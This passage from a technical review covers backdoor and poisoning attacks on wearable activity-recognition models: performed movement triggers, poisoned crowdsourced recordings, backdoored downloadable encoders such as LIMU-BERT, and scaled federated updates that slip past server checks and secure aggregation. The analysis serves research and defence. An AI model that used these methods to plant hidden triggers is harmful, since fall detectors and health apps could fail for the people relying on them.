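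Some trigger movements cannot be combined with certain activities. A person can twist a wrist while sitting, standing or walking, but not easily while carrying shopping. Nobody can stamp while lying down, and a deep sideways bend interrupts a walk. Someone in the middle of a real fall is unlikely to manage a twist, a stamp or a bend.

As with hard shaking, a clean model may label two stamps by someone standing still as "walking", so "walking" is a poor target class for that trigger. "Lying down" would be a better target for testing a backdoor because stamping looks nothing like it.

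### Where the window cuts the movement

The wearer can't tell when one window ends and the next begins. In UCI HAR, each 2.56-second window overlaps the next by 1.28 seconds. A one-second movement is shorter than this overlap, so at least one window will contain all of it.

Suppose that a twist starts u seconds after a window opens, with u between 0 and 1.28. That window always contains the whole twist, and so does the previous window if u is 0.28 or less. Otherwise, the previous window contains only the beginning and the next window contains only the end. At u = 0.78, for example, each of those two windows contains half a second of the twist. If the timing is random, there is a 22% chance that two windows contain the whole twist and a 78% chance that only one does, with a fragment in the window on either side.

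Longer movements are less likely to fit within a single window. If a sideways bend and return takes two seconds, it fits only when it starts in the first 0.56 seconds of a window, which happens 44% of the time. The wearer can repeat the movement until one window captures all of it, and would have to repeat it anyway if the app takes a majority vote over several windows.

Fragments of the trigger movement also affect training. If an attacker twists repeatedly through a recording and gives the whole recording one false label, windows that contain only half a twist get that label too. The network may then learn to respond to half a twist, which would make the trigger easier to perform, both deliberately and by accident.

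### How often it happens by accident

With a new window every 1.28 seconds, a person who is awake for 16 hours produces 45,000 windows. If 0.1% of them activate the backdoor by accident, the model gives 45 false answers a day. Reducing that to one a day would require an accidental activation rate of about 0.002%.

A user might well notice 45 wrong labels a day, but the developer's test set would probably not reveal the problem. At a rate of 0.1%, only about three of UCI HAR's 2,947 test windows would activate the backdoor, and volunteers performing six scripted activities have little reason to twist a wrist or reach for a bag.

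To measure accidental twists, Kerber and colleagues had six volunteers wear a smartwatch in place of their own watch for a total of 435.1 hours, mostly during working hours, and ran the recogniser over the recordings. In *Twist 'n' Knock*, Cannanure, Chen and Mankoff (2016) ran a similar test for knocks with 11 people who each wore a watch for two hours. They defined a knock as two large spikes within a second followed by half a second of stillness. A knock is the nearest measured equivalent to a double stamp, although the sensor was on the wrist. The last column scales the measured rates up to 16 hours.

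| Movement | False detections | Hours recorded | Per 16-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single wrist twist | 608 | 435.1 | 22 |
| Double wrist twist | 10 | 435.1 | 0.4 |
| Double knock | 264 | 22 | 192 |
| Twist with double knock | 2 | 22 | 1.5 |

A single wrist twist happens too often to be a discreet trigger. If only whole twists activate the backdoor, 22 twists a day affect about 27 windows, or 0.06% of the day's total. If fragments of a twist also activate it, the same 22 twists affect about 62 windows, or 0.14%. The 0.1% used in the calculation above is therefore realistic for a simple wrist movement.

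Requiring two twists within two seconds, rather than one, cuts accidental detections by a factor of about 60. The recogniser still found ten double twists in the 435 hours. Fewer than one would be expected if everyday twists occurred at random times, so they presumably come in runs, as when someone uses a screwdriver. Combining different movements seems to work at least as well. Cannanure and colleagues required a twist along with the knocks. This cut false detections from 264 to 2, and the system still recognised 93% of deliberate attempts. Two events are too few to give a precise rate, and both came from one participant, who had taken the watch off to shower.

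The number of accidental activations also varies a lot between people. Kerber and colleagues tested a movement like a biceps curl and found 126 false detections, 124 of them from two of the six volunteers. An attacker who tested a trigger only against their own habits could badly misjudge how often other people would activate it by accident.

Designers of gesture controls already have ways to avoid gestures that people make by chance. *MAGIC Summoning* (2013) describes a tool that searches a library of everyday sensor data and suggests short gestures that are unlikely to occur in it. *DoubleFlip* tested a deliberate phone gesture against 2,100 hours of motion data from 99 people and found very few false detections. An attacker could choose a trigger in the same way. No comparable count seems to exist for stamps at the ankle or bends at the hip, and whole-body gestures may be harder to distinguish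 from ordinary movement. *A Dataset of Naturally Occurring, Whole-Body Background Activity to Reduce Gesture Conflicts* (2015) presents 52 person-hours of living-room activity recorded with cameras and motion tracking, on which an established gesture recogniser produced a very large number of false positives.

All these rates come from recognisers built to reject near misses. A poisoned network might do worse, because its training data contains few near misses. The attacker could try to correct this by also contributing single twists with their true labels, so that the network learns to respond only to double twists.

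### Bending, nodding and crossing hands for a camera

The closest experiment with performed triggers uses a depth camera. In skeleton-based action recognition, software reduces a person to the positions of 25 joints, and a network classifies how those joints move. In *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in such networks that are triggered by nodding, bending sideways or crossing the hands in front of the body.

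The researchers added the triggers to the training data by editing existing recordings, rather than asking anyone to perform them. For a sideways bend, they chose how far the spine should lean, calculated the joint angles needed, and moved the head, arms and upper body to match. They varied the duration and size of the movement at random so that the network would not learn one exact version. They then changed the label to the target class, which was "drink water" in one dataset and "bow" in another.

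Zheng and colleagues tested this with three networks and three datasets. The best known dataset, NTU RGB+D, contains 56,880 recordings of 40 people performing 60 actions. On its clean recordings, the poisoned networks' accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the unpoisoned networks' at every poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%.

The researchers then had people perform the triggers in front of a Kinect camera. They made 3,400 recordings in five indoor and outdoor settings and used them only for testing. They combined the triggers with 17 common actions, such as kicking and sitting down, and asked for both slight and exaggerated versions. The table gives the ASR, averaged here over the nine combinations of network and dataset.

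| Trigger | 1% poisoning, edited recordings | 1% poisoning, performed | 2% poisoning, edited recordings | 2% poisoning, performed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodding | 80% | 39% | 95% | 67% |
| Bending sideways | 93% | 75% | 96% | 90% |
| Crossing hands | 88% | 67% | 96% | 87% |

At 2% poisoning, the three triggers are almost equally effective in edited recordings, but when real people perform them, nodding loses 28 points and bending loses only 6. The edit for a nod moves little more than the head, while the edit for a bend moves most of the upper body, so a camera's measurement errors would probably hide a nod more easily. With 2% poisoning, 14 of the 27 results on the performed triggers exceeded 85%, and none of those 14 was for nodding. Zheng and colleagues say that most of the networks exceeded 85%.

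They report neither a no-trigger baseline nor a clean-model control, but the results at the lowest poisoning rates are a partial substitute. On NTU RGB+D, bending sideways succeeds only 7–19% of the time at 0.1% poisoning and above 92% at 5%. A clean network would be unlikely to do better than the barely poisoned ones, so most of the effect at 5% must come from training on poisoned data. But on PKU-MMD, the same movement succeeds 96–97% of the time at 0.1% poisoning, while nodding succeeds less than 4% of the time. The target class in PKU-MMD is "bow", and a clean network might well mistake a sideways bend for a bow, in which case the poisoning adds little.

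Zheng and colleagues also tested clean-label poisoning, adding small computed disturbances that made the original action harder to learn so the network would rely more on the trigger. Even when they altered 90% of the target class, no combination quite reached 80% success, and nodding reached at most 40% on the largest dataset. They evaluated this attack only on edited recordings, so they didn't test what a volunteer providing wearable data could do if the sessions were on video. That volunteer would have to use clean-label poisoning, but couldn't add the computed disturbances without access to the files.

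### A metal plate for a radar

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, Bi, Singha and colleagues attacked a system that recognises hand activities from millimetre-wave radar reflections. Instead of a movement, the trigger is a square of aluminium, 2 or 4 inches wide, that the attacker tapes to their body. Three people performed six activities, such as pushing and swiping left, at 12 positions in a hallway, which gave 8,640 recordings. The clean model classified 99.42% of its test recordings correctly.

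To poison a recording, the researchers replaced eight of its 32 frames with frames that showed the plate. They used a trained copy of the system to find the frames that most influenced its output, and a radar simulation to find the place on the body where the plate would change the network's features most. In a classroom, the attack succeeded 84% of the time, and 82% with the plate hidden under clothing. Without the best frames and position, it succeeded 48% of the time. It worked better when the target was the mirror image of the real activity, such as "pull" for a push, than when the two movements followed different paths.

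Bi and colleagues describe an attacker who supplies a small portion of the training data, but their 84% result comes from a high injection rate of 0.4. They don't say what the rate is a fraction of. If it means 40% of the recordings of the attacked activity, the poisoned recordings would make up about 7% of a dataset with six equal classes.

The network could also have linked the target label partly to the classroom or to the attacker's body, because the clean training data came from the hallway, while the frames with the plate appear to come from the classroom where the researchers tested the attack. The plate clearly had an effect, since moving it to a worse place, such as the leg, lowered success from 84% to 66%. But Bi and colleagues don't say which room their clean accuracy covers. To isolate the plate's effect, they would need to report a no-trigger baseline for the same person in the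 same classroom.

### From a whole skeleton to one point on the body

The skeleton experiments partly support the idea of a movement trigger for an IMU, because they show that a network can learn a movement from varied examples and then recognise it when real people perform it with different effort and during different actions. The radar experiment is less relevant, because an accelerometer can't detect a piece of aluminium. The nearest equivalent for a wearable might be a loose strap that lets the device rattle.

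The biggest difference between skeleton and wearable data is how much of the body they cover. A skeleton has separate numbers for the arms and legs, so crossing the hands as a trigger leaves the data for a kick largely unchanged. An IMU measures movement at only one point, so its signal mixes the trigger with the activity. A nod would barely register on a watch. *BadHMP* (2024) attacks systems that predict a person's next movements from a skeleton, using a trigger in which one arm either stays fairly still or follows a set path. A watch could detect a still arm during a walk, but many people walk with a hand in a pocket or on a pram, so they would often activate the backdoor by accident.

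It is also harder to edit a movement into an IMU recording than into a skeleton. A twist turns the sensor itself, so the signal from walking moves to different channels. If two channels read y and z, a turn through angle θ changes them to

y' = y cos θ + z sin θ
z' = −y sin θ + z cos θ

If a sensor makes a quarter turn, readings of 2 and 9 on two of its axes become 9 and −2. An attacker who records a twist while sitting and adds those readings to a window of walking data would therefore get data that no real twist produces. Nodding shows how much less effective a trigger can be when performed than when edited into the data, even with a camera, and the drop could be larger with wearable sensors.

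An attacker can avoid this by performing the trigger for the training data too. About 60 one-second twists, recorded in a few minutes, would supply the 74 windows needed to poison 1% of UCI HAR.

### An experiment that would test it

No published study appears to have tested a body movement as a backdoor trigger in an inertial activity recogniser. Briston and colleagues, like Chathoth and Lee, alter the recorded signal instead. Testing a performed movement would not require unusual equipment.

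About twenty volunteers would wear sensors on the wrist, hip and ankle while doing ordinary activities on camera. Another person, acting as the attacker, would record a few minutes of a movement such as a double twist during several activities, and the researchers would label those windows of sensor data "lying down". They would train one set of models with the attacker's windows and another without them, and repeat the training several times because results can vary between runs.

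The attacker would return on another day, strap the devices on again, and do each activity with and without the twist in the same room. This would give the ASR, the no-trigger baseline and the clean-model control, and would keep the room or the fit of the strap from being mistaken for the trigger. Volunteers who contributed no training data would learn the movement from a short demonstration and do the same. The researchers should also test single twists, slow twists and twists with the arm hanging down to find out what the network has learned.

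To count accidental activations, researchers would have people who know nothing about the trigger wear the devices in everyday life. A model can output "lying down" by mistake for other reasons, so the researchers would count only episodes in which the poisoned model gives that label and the clean model doesn't. If they count none in a given period, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below about three per period. Showing that accidental activations happen less than once a week would therefore take at least three weeks of waking wear, or 336 hours, with no activations. Kerber and colleagues collected more hours than that from six people, but the differences between their volunteers suggest that it would be better to spread the hours over many more people.

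Even if a trigger worked only when the attacker performed it, the attacker could use it to make the model mislabel their own activity. If it also worked for people who had just learned it, the attacker could teach it to anyone with the same device.

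## Poisoned contributions, labels and pre-trained encoders

A trigger has no effect until a model has learned it in training. An attacker can teach a model the trigger by contributing recordings to the training set or, in federated learning, by sending poisoned model updates. They can also tamper with a partly trained network that a developer downloads and builds on.

### From a volunteer's phone to the training set

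Close supervision like UCI HAR's lets a dishonest volunteer control only how they move, but it also keeps datasets small. Shahid and colleagues point out that WISDM, another popular activity dataset, has data from 51 people, and MHealth has data from ten.

In a crowdsourced collection, a volunteer might open an app, choose "walking" from a list, put the phone in a pocket, walk for two minutes and press stop. The app uploads the recording with the chosen label, although nobody has watched the volunteer walk. The developer's software then cuts the recording into windows and adds them to the training set.

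| Step | What an attacker can do | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Performing the activity | Add a double wrist twist to a real walk | Video of the session |
| Choosing the label | Walk, but select "lying down" | Video, or a test of whether the signal fits the label |
| Uploading the file | Change a few readings, or send near-copies of one recording | A search for duplicates, though small edits are hard to spot |
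| Storing the data | Change many recordings or labels at once, with staff access | A comparison with the original uploads |

A developer who buys or generates synthetic recordings also has to trust whoever runs the generator, and Briston and colleagues assume that this operator is the attacker.

As a compromise, Shahid and colleagues suggest filming some sessions and using those trusted recordings to check the labels of the rest. This could catch a walk labelled "lying down", but it would be unlikely to flag a real walk labelled "walking" that contains several double twists. A clean-label attacker needs to submit only walks of that second kind.

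### Why a reviewer can't just look

A wrong label is harder to spot on motion data than on a photograph. Almost anyone can see that a photograph of a dog labelled "cat" is wrong, but a window of motion data is a set of wavy lines, usually three for acceleration and three for rotation. *Membership Inference Against Self-supervised IMU Sensing Applications* describes such readings as hard for people to interpret and slower to label than images.

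Some labelling errors are still visible. In plots by Zhao and colleagues, the lines for standing are almost flat, while those for walking rise and fall regularly. The researchers turn this difference into an automatic test. It adds up the strength of all frequencies above 3 Hz in each window and calls the window "dynamic" if the total exceeds 100 and "static" otherwise. They built the test for a study of privacy, but a developer could use it to screen labels. It should catch most walks submitted as "sitting", but it can't catch sitting submitted as "standing" because both are static. The researchers also warn that their data may not separate going upstairs from going downstairs. An attacker could therefore evade the test by choosing a false label from the same broad group as the true one.

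A trigger movement is harder to notice than a false label. A double twist in the middle of a walk could be someone adjusting a sleeve, whereas a coloured patch in the corner of a photograph looks out of place. Odd-looking traces are also common in unpoisoned data, for instance when a phone turns over in a pocket.

Photographs also have the advantage that a reviewer can relabel them years later by looking at them. If nobody filmed the volunteer during a motion recording, the volunteer may be the only person who knows what they were doing.

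### How much one person can contribute

UCI HAR's 10,299 windows come from 30 people, so each person supplies about 343 windows, or 3.3% of the dataset, from just over seven minutes of recording.

The table shows how that share changes in larger collections if each contributor sends 343 windows. The windows are spread evenly over six activities, except those from one dishonest contributor, who gives all 343 the same target label.

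| People | Windows in total | Contributor's share of all data | Contributor's share of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10,299 | 3.3% | 17% |
| 300 | 103,000 | 0.33% | 2.0% |
| 30,000 | 10.3 million | 0.0033% | 0.02% |

The two shares can differ even more if the target class is rare. Suppose falls make up 1% of the honest data in the 300-person collection. A contributor who labels all 343 of their windows "fall" then supplies a quarter of that class but still only 0.33% of the whole dataset.

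Clean-label poisoning limits the contributor to their genuine windows of the target class, and in the 30-person collection they have about 57. If all 57 carry the trigger, they make up 3.3% of the class but only 0.56% of the dataset. A reported poisoning rate of 3.3% could therefore mean 57 windows or 343, so researchers need to state whether it is a share of the class or of the dataset.

No published experiment shows how much of a wearable dataset must be poisoned for a movement trigger to work. In Zheng and colleagues' camera experiments on NTU RGB+D, a sideways bend seldom worked as a trigger when 0.1% of the data was poisoned, but nearly always did at 5%. If wearable data gave similar results, one person's contribution might be enough in a 30-person dataset, doubtful in a 300-person one and useless in a 30,000-person one.

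That assumes the developer limits how much each person can send. Without a limit, one contributor could supply 1% of the 300-person collection with about 1,040 windows, or 22 minutes of recording. In the 30,000-person collection, 1% is about 104,000 windows, or 37 hours, which someone could record by wearing the phone for a few days. A script that made slightly altered copies could produce that many much faster. Limiting how much each contributor can send, and stopping one person from opening hundreds of accounts, may therefore protect a developer more than recruiting thousands of extra volunteers.

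A large collection of everyday recordings also makes common movements harder to use as triggers, because honest contributors make the same movements and their windows are correctly labelled. At the rate that Kerber and colleagues measured in everyday life, 10.3 million windows from wrist-worn devices would include about 6,200 with a complete single twist. The attacker's 343 windows would be a small minority of all the twists in the data, so the network would be unlikely to learn to link a twist to the target class. For double twists, the same calculation gives fewer than 100 windows from honest contributors, so this rarer trigger would be easier to train into the network, and it is also less likely to be set off by accident.

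### What random wrong labels do to a model

To their knowledge, Shahid and colleagues were the first to test label flipping on sensor-based activity recognition. Their attacker poses as an ordinary contributor and knows the training algorithm and part of the dataset. They concede that assuming this much knowledge is "a bit unrealistic".

The attack they tested does not need that knowledge. The full version picks windows at random, gives each a random wrong label, trains a model, and repeats this to find the most damaging selection. They stopped after one selection in the experiments.

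They trained four kinds of model on UCI HAR. A multilayer perceptron is a small neural network, and a decision tree sorts windows by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to their features. A random forest combines the votes of many trees. XGBoost builds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

| Labels flipped | Multilayer perceptron | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
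|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| 1% | 93% | 83% | 92% | 93% |
| 5% | 77% | 65% | 84% | 83% |
| 10% | 71% | 63% | 80% | 80% |
| 15% | 39% | 35% | 56% | 55% |
| 20% | 27% | 27% | 45% | 45% |
| 25% | 21% | 21% | 35% | 35% |
| 30% | 19% | 18% | 27% | 27% |

With 1% of the labels flipped, no model lost more than three points. At 5%, the decision tree lost 21 points and the random forest only 8. At 30%, the perceptron and the decision tree did barely better than guessing among six activities.

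These losses are surprisingly large. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, 70% of the windows for each activity still have the right label, and each of the five wrong labels appears on only about 6%. A model that copied the label of the most similar training window would lose roughly 30% of its correct answers. The perceptron lost 80% of its correct answers, and even the random forest lost 71%. The perceptron's accuracy falls by only 6 points as the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 10%, then by 32 points as it rises from 10% to 15%. Shahid and colleagues don't explain either result, and with one random selection at each setting, it's impossible to tell how much is due to chance.

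The experiment also differs from an attack by one dishonest person. A single UCI HAR training volunteer who mislabelled everything could produce roughly the same 5% flipping rate, but Shahid and colleagues scattered the flips across the training data. A real contributor's false labels would all be attached to one person's movements, so they might do less harm to predictions for other people.

### From wrong labels to a backdoor

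Label flipping shows how a contributor could get false labels into a training set, but not that they could plant a backdoor, because the flipped windows share no trigger and aren't all assigned to one target class.

Deliberately choosing the labels is not enough to create a backdoor either. Shahid and colleagues describe an attacker who makes a model classify a fall caused by a heart attack as sitting. If the attacker did this by relabelling falls, the model would tend to miss such falls for every user, with or without a trigger.

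Besides using one trigger and one target label throughout, the attacker should send correctly labelled windows of the same activities without the trigger. Otherwise the network could link the target label to the attacker's gait, phone or pocket, which all their windows share. If all of the attacker's walking windows contain a double twist and are labelled "lying down", the network may treat the attacker's walk as the trigger. The attacker might not notice, because the backdoor would seem to work in their own tests, even though it would fail for a friend who performed the same double twist.

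Splitting 343 windows evenly between triggered and ordinary recordings leaves about 170 poisoned windows, or 1.7% of the 30-person dataset.

### Encoders that other people download

Attackers can also exploit the difficulty of labelling motion data. Accelerometer recordings remain hard to annotate and datasets from everyday life are limited, according to Logacjov, Herland and colleagues. Some researchers have therefore turned to self-supervised learning, in which a network first trains on recordings without activity labels. It might learn to fill in hidden readings, or to recognise two altered copies of the same window as a pair.

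The result is an encoder, a network that converts each window into a list of numbers called a representation. A developer adds a small classifier that turns representations into labels and trains it on a modest set of labelled windows. The developer can leave the encoder unchanged or fine-tune it by adjusting its weights along with the classifier's.

LIMU-BERT is a lightweight encoder of this kind for IMU data. In their privacy study, Zhao and colleagues tested it and another encoder on three activity datasets. Classifiers built on the encoders were usually more than 90% accurate, but only about 80% accurate for new users in one dataset. Results like these make a ready-made encoder attractive to a developer who has little labelled data.

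An attacker who backdoors a downloadable encoder builds the backdoor into its weights, so recruiting more volunteers doesn't dilute it. *BadEncoder* (2021) introduced this attack for images, where classifiers built on the encoder inherit its backdoor. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024) distinguishes this from poisoning the public data an encoder learns from, which an attacker can do without altering the training itself. For motion data, that attacker could again be a dishonest contributor, but the recordings would have no labels to check.

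*Data-Free Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Human Activity Recognition Models* (Zhao and Wang, 2025) applies the idea to activity recognition. Its keywords include radio frequency fingerprinting, so its method is probably close to the one the same group developed for radio signals. The mechanism and all the results below come from that radio work, and the numbers for motion data could be quite different.

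### Tying triggers to representations

Radio fingerprinting identifies a wireless device by tiny manufacturing flaws that affect its signal. *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacks encoders trained for this task. One of them is a modified LIMU-BERT, which connects the experiments to wearables more directly than the subject suggests.

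"Data-free" doesn't mean that the attacker uses no data. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat*, define it as having no access to the victim's training or test data. The attacker instead uses unlabelled recordings from somewhere else, and proceeds as follows:

1. Download a clean encoder f and make a copy, f′.
2. Choose eight triggers t₁ to t₈. In the radio experiments these are short bursts of random noise, some of them mirror images of others.
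3. Choose a different representation e₁ to e₈ for each trigger. One is all zeros, one is the same number repeated, and the rest are waves of different frequencies and heights.
4. Add triggers to 10% of the substitute recordings and retrain f′.
5. Publish f′ as an improved version of the original.

The retraining minimises a sum of two errors:

total loss = error between f′(x) and f(x) on clean recordings + error between f′(x + tⱼ) and eⱼ on triggered recordings

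The clean part keeps the encoder useful by giving ordinary signals almost the same representations as before. The triggered part maps any signal containing trigger j to the representation eⱼ, regardless of the rest of the signal. The attacker needs no labels for either part.

Substitute data can work because an encoder brings different datasets closer together. Zhao and colleagues plotted data from six devices across two datasets and found a clear gap between the datasets in the raw signals and a much smaller one in the encoder's representations. A response learned on one dataset therefore has a good chance of carrying over to another.

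### What the radio experiments found

Zhao and colleagues built classifiers on nine kinds of poisoned encoder and tested each on five sets of devices. The classifiers gave triggered inputs the wrong device label 73–99% of the time, depending on the encoder and the set of devices. This rate counts any wrong label, including errors the classifier would have made without the trigger, so it differs from the attack success rate used for other backdoors. On one set of devices, some classifiers mislabelled more than 40% of clean inputs.

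The clearest evidence comes from a set of 58 Wi-Fi cards. All nine poisoned classifiers were at least 95% accurate on clean inputs but mislabelled 87–97% of triggered ones. When Zhao and colleagues added triggers to the inputs of a clean encoder, accuracy on this set fell by only 0.02 points, so the effect comes almost entirely from the tampering. The motion-sensor experiments lack this clean-model control.

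The backdoor also largely survived fine-tuning on clean data, which contains no triggers and so never corrects the encoder's response to them. The response can still weaken by accident as the weights change. Once fine-tuning updated 60% of the weights, the error rate on triggered inputs dropped slightly for the encoder based on LIMU-BERT, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the encoder's small size. In a separate test, small encoders were also worse than large ones at retaining many triggers. Encoders for watches and phones are often small, so a backdoor in one might be less durable than the radio results as a whole suggest.

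### Why the attacker may not choose the label

The attacker chooses the representation that the trigger produces, but the developer's classifier determines its label. Suppose that a representation has two numbers and that the trigger always produces (4, 1). A fitness app might use the first number as its score for "walking" and the second as its score for "sitting", so the trigger gives "walking". A fall detector built on the same encoder might use the first number as its score for "no fall" and twice the second as its score for "fall". The trigger then gives "no fall", by 4 to 2. If retraining the detector changes the multiplier from 2 to 5, the "fall" score rises to 5 and the same trigger raises a false alarm.

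Zhao and colleagues therefore planted eight triggers rather than one, and counted how many different devices the triggers led to. All eight led to different devices in only 5 of the 45 combinations, and in one combination they led to just two. In a model with six activities, at least two of the eight triggers must share a label, and none may lead to the label the attacker wants.

The error rate alone doesn't show whether a trigger reliably produces one label. With ten equally common devices, 90% of the labels are wrong whether the trigger makes the classifier label every input as the same device or guess at random. On the ten-device set that Zhao and colleagues recorded themselves, the error rates were all between 89% and 91%, which fits either explanation. A thief trying to unlock a phone, or a wearer trying to fake a particular activity, needs the same label every time.

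An attacker who can use the finished product can easily get round the problem by buying the watch, trying each trigger and noting which label appears. They would have to repeat the test after every update that retrains the classifier, and with noise triggers they would also need access to the signal inside the device. A movement trigger would not need that access. The attacker could record unlabelled double twists during several activities and use them in step 4 instead of the noise, but no published experiment appears to have tried this.

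## Backdoors through federated training on wearables

In federated learning, each watch or phone trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's weights, so its recordings stay on the device. This suits wearables because movement data is private, and because a single device has too little data and computing power to train a robust model alone, as *Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices* (2024) points out. Aouedi, Sacco and colleagues (2024) survey work on the approach in *Federated Learning for Human Activity Recognition*.

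Federated learning also removes most of the checks that a developer can run on a central dataset. The developer can't compare labels with recordings or search for duplicates, because the recordings never leave the device. A dishonest participant can submit an update without any recordings, since the server receives only a list of numbers.

### One round of federated averaging

A round of training goes as follows:

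1. The server sends the current shared model, G, to some of the devices.
2. Each of these devices trains the model on its own labelled windows, which produces a local model, L.
3. The device sends back its update, L − G, with one number for each weight.
4. The server combines the updates and adds the result to G.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the last step as:

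new G = G + (η / n) × (sum of the m updates)

Here n is the total number of devices, m is the number picked for this round, and η is the server's learning rate, which sets how far one round can move the model. If η equals n/m, the new model is the average of the m local models. With 100 watches, ten picked per round and η = 10, each update has a weight of one tenth in that average.

Google's original method, FedAvg, also gives more weight to devices with more training examples (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020, *FLTrust*). A device can easily gain influence by overstating its count if the server doesn't verify it. If ten watches hold 343 windows each and one of them claims 3,430, its weight in the average rises from 10% to 53%.

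### Training on triggered windows

Suppose a dishonest user's watch holds 343 windows, about as many as one UCI HAR volunteer supplied, spread evenly over six activities. The user adds a double-twist trigger to 86 windows of other activities, labels them "sitting", trains the model and returns the update. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) uses a small activity network with about 177,500 weights, so an update to it is a list of about 177,500 numbers, and no reviewer could spot the trigger by reading them.

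Averaging weakens the backdoor because the other nine watches train on data without the trigger, so their updates dilute the poisoned one. Honest training in later rounds tends to erase what is left. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker who only poisons training data has to be selected for training often, and that even then the backdoor develops slowly.

In a large federated system, the server may never pick the attacker's device. If it chooses 100 of a million watches at random for each round, a single watch has a 63% chance of taking part at least once in 10,000 rounds. However, developers may keep updating a model after release, and an attacker can enrol many devices, both of which raise the chance of being picked.

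### Replacing the shared model in one round

In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that an attacker who is picked only once can overcome the dilution by enlarging the update. The attacker first trains a backdoored model X that still performs well on ordinary inputs, and wants the server's next model to be X. If the honest updates roughly cancel out, the attacker needs

G + (η / n) × (attacker's update) = X

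and therefore sends

attacker's update = (n / η) × (X − G)

The scaling factor n/η exactly cancels the server's averaging. According to *Attack of the Tails* (2020), if the server weights each device by its number of examples, the factor becomes the total number of examples in the round divided by the number on the attacker's device.

With 100 watches and η = 10, the factor is 10. Suppose one weight is now 0.50, the attacker wants it to be 0.90, and the nine honest updates sum to zero.

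| What the dishonest watch sends | Effect after averaging | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, unscaled | +0.04 | 0.54 |
| 4.00, scaled by 10 | +0.40 | 0.90 |
| 4.00, which the server cuts to a limit of 0.50 | +0.05 | 0.55 |

With the limit, the attacker would need eight rounds to move the weight to 0.90, even if honest watches never moved it back. Eight dishonest watches would also be enough to reach 0.90 in one round, but they would be most of the watches in that round.

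In practice, servers usually limit the length of the whole update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. An attacker who knows the limit S can multiply the update by S divided by the update's length, which makes it as large as the server allows. To get past more elaborate checks, Bagdasaryan and colleagues add a penalty to the attacker's training so that the model learns the backdoor while staying close to what those checks treat as normal.

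The image experiment simulated 100 participants, with ten taking part in each round. The backdoor made the classifier label cars with some unusual feature, such as racing stripes, as birds. After one poisoned update, the attack's success rate rose to almost 100% and then declined gradually, with no effect on ordinary accuracy. Poisoning the attacker's data without scaling the update failed in the same test. The near-100% rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because it was measured on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three held-out pictures.

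In a second experiment, on predicting the next word in Reddit posts, eight dishonest participants out of about 80,000 were enough for 50% success. Data poisoning needed far more, though the paper gives two figures: 400 in its introduction and 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000, in its results section.

Using striped cars as a backdoor trigger is similar to using a movement, since the attacker doesn't have to edit the input in either case. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the model forgot a backdoor triggered by green cars faster than one triggered by cars in front of a striped wall, and suspect that this was because honest participants' pictures were more like the green cars. If they are right, a single wrist twist would also be a poor trigger for federated training, because honest wearers keep sending updates based on ordinary twists.

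Later work suggests that scaling is less dependable than the equation implies. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), multiplying the malicious weights by 5 or 10 raised attack success only slightly and lowered accuracy. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that honest updates didn't cancel out in practice, so it tuned the factor by experiment. It needed larger factors when participants had similar data. This result, though from images, suggests that an attacker might need less scaling among wearers, whose data differs a lot.

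### Honest wearers who look suspicious

A server that inspects updates looks for ones that differ from the rest. But in activity recognition, benign updates also differ, because people move differently and wear or carry their devices differently. For example, one person wears the watch loosely, another carries the phone in a handbag, and a third pushes a wheelchair or drags one foot. Updates from a phone at the hip and a watch on the wrist can even change the same model weight in opposite directions.

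The mix of activities also varies from person to person. In the example above, the 86 false labels raise the share of "sitting" windows on the attacker's watch from 17% to 42%. An office worker's watch could easily record a higher share with no false labels. Because there are only six labels, the attacker's target class is also likely to be one that is common in many honest users' data.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that this is a problem with federated learning in general. Its purpose is to learn from people whose data is unusual, so the server has to accept updates that diverge from the shared model, and an attacker can hide a malicious update among them.

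Bouchiha and colleagues measured how much screening weakens when participants' data differ, although they used traffic signs instead of movement data. M-Krum, a defence that keeps the updates closest to one another, held an attack called A3FL to 5% success when participants had similar data, but the attack succeeded 85% of the time when their data differed. Another screening method, SPP, held the attack to 5% in both cases.

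### Hiding updates or inspecting them

Federated training keeps recordings on the device, but the model updates still reveal something about them. *Label Leakage in Federated Inertial-based Human Activity Recognition* (2025) reports recovering people's activity labels from their updates with well over 90% accuracy on two datasets. In *Private Data Leakage*, a malicious server could determine with 92% accuracy, across five activity datasets, whether particular data had been used in training.

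Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, suppose one watch wants to send 0.2 and another 0.3. They privately agree on a random number, say 7, which the first adds to its update and the second subtracts, so they send 7.2 and −6.7. Neither value alone reveals a watch's update, but the two add up to the correct sum, 0.5.

Secure aggregation also hides an attacker's update. If one watch sends 4.00 and nine send about zero, the server can recover only the total, about 4. The total would be about the same if all ten watches sent 0.4, so the server can't detect the extreme value. It also can't enforce a size limit on individual values it can't see. The watches could apply the limit themselves, but an attacker's watch would skip that step unless it had to prove compliance. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation makes their attack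 easier.

Chu (2026), who works on recognising sports movements, calls for both secure aggregation and averaging that resists outliers. Ordinary versions of the two are incompatible, because secure aggregation hides the individual updates that outlier-resistant averaging has to compare. One compromise would be to combine updates securely in groups of ten watches and have the server compare the group totals. A heavily scaled update would still make its group's total stand out, but the server would have to discard the group's nine honest updates too, and could not tell which watch to exclude next time.

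### What defences do to an unusual update

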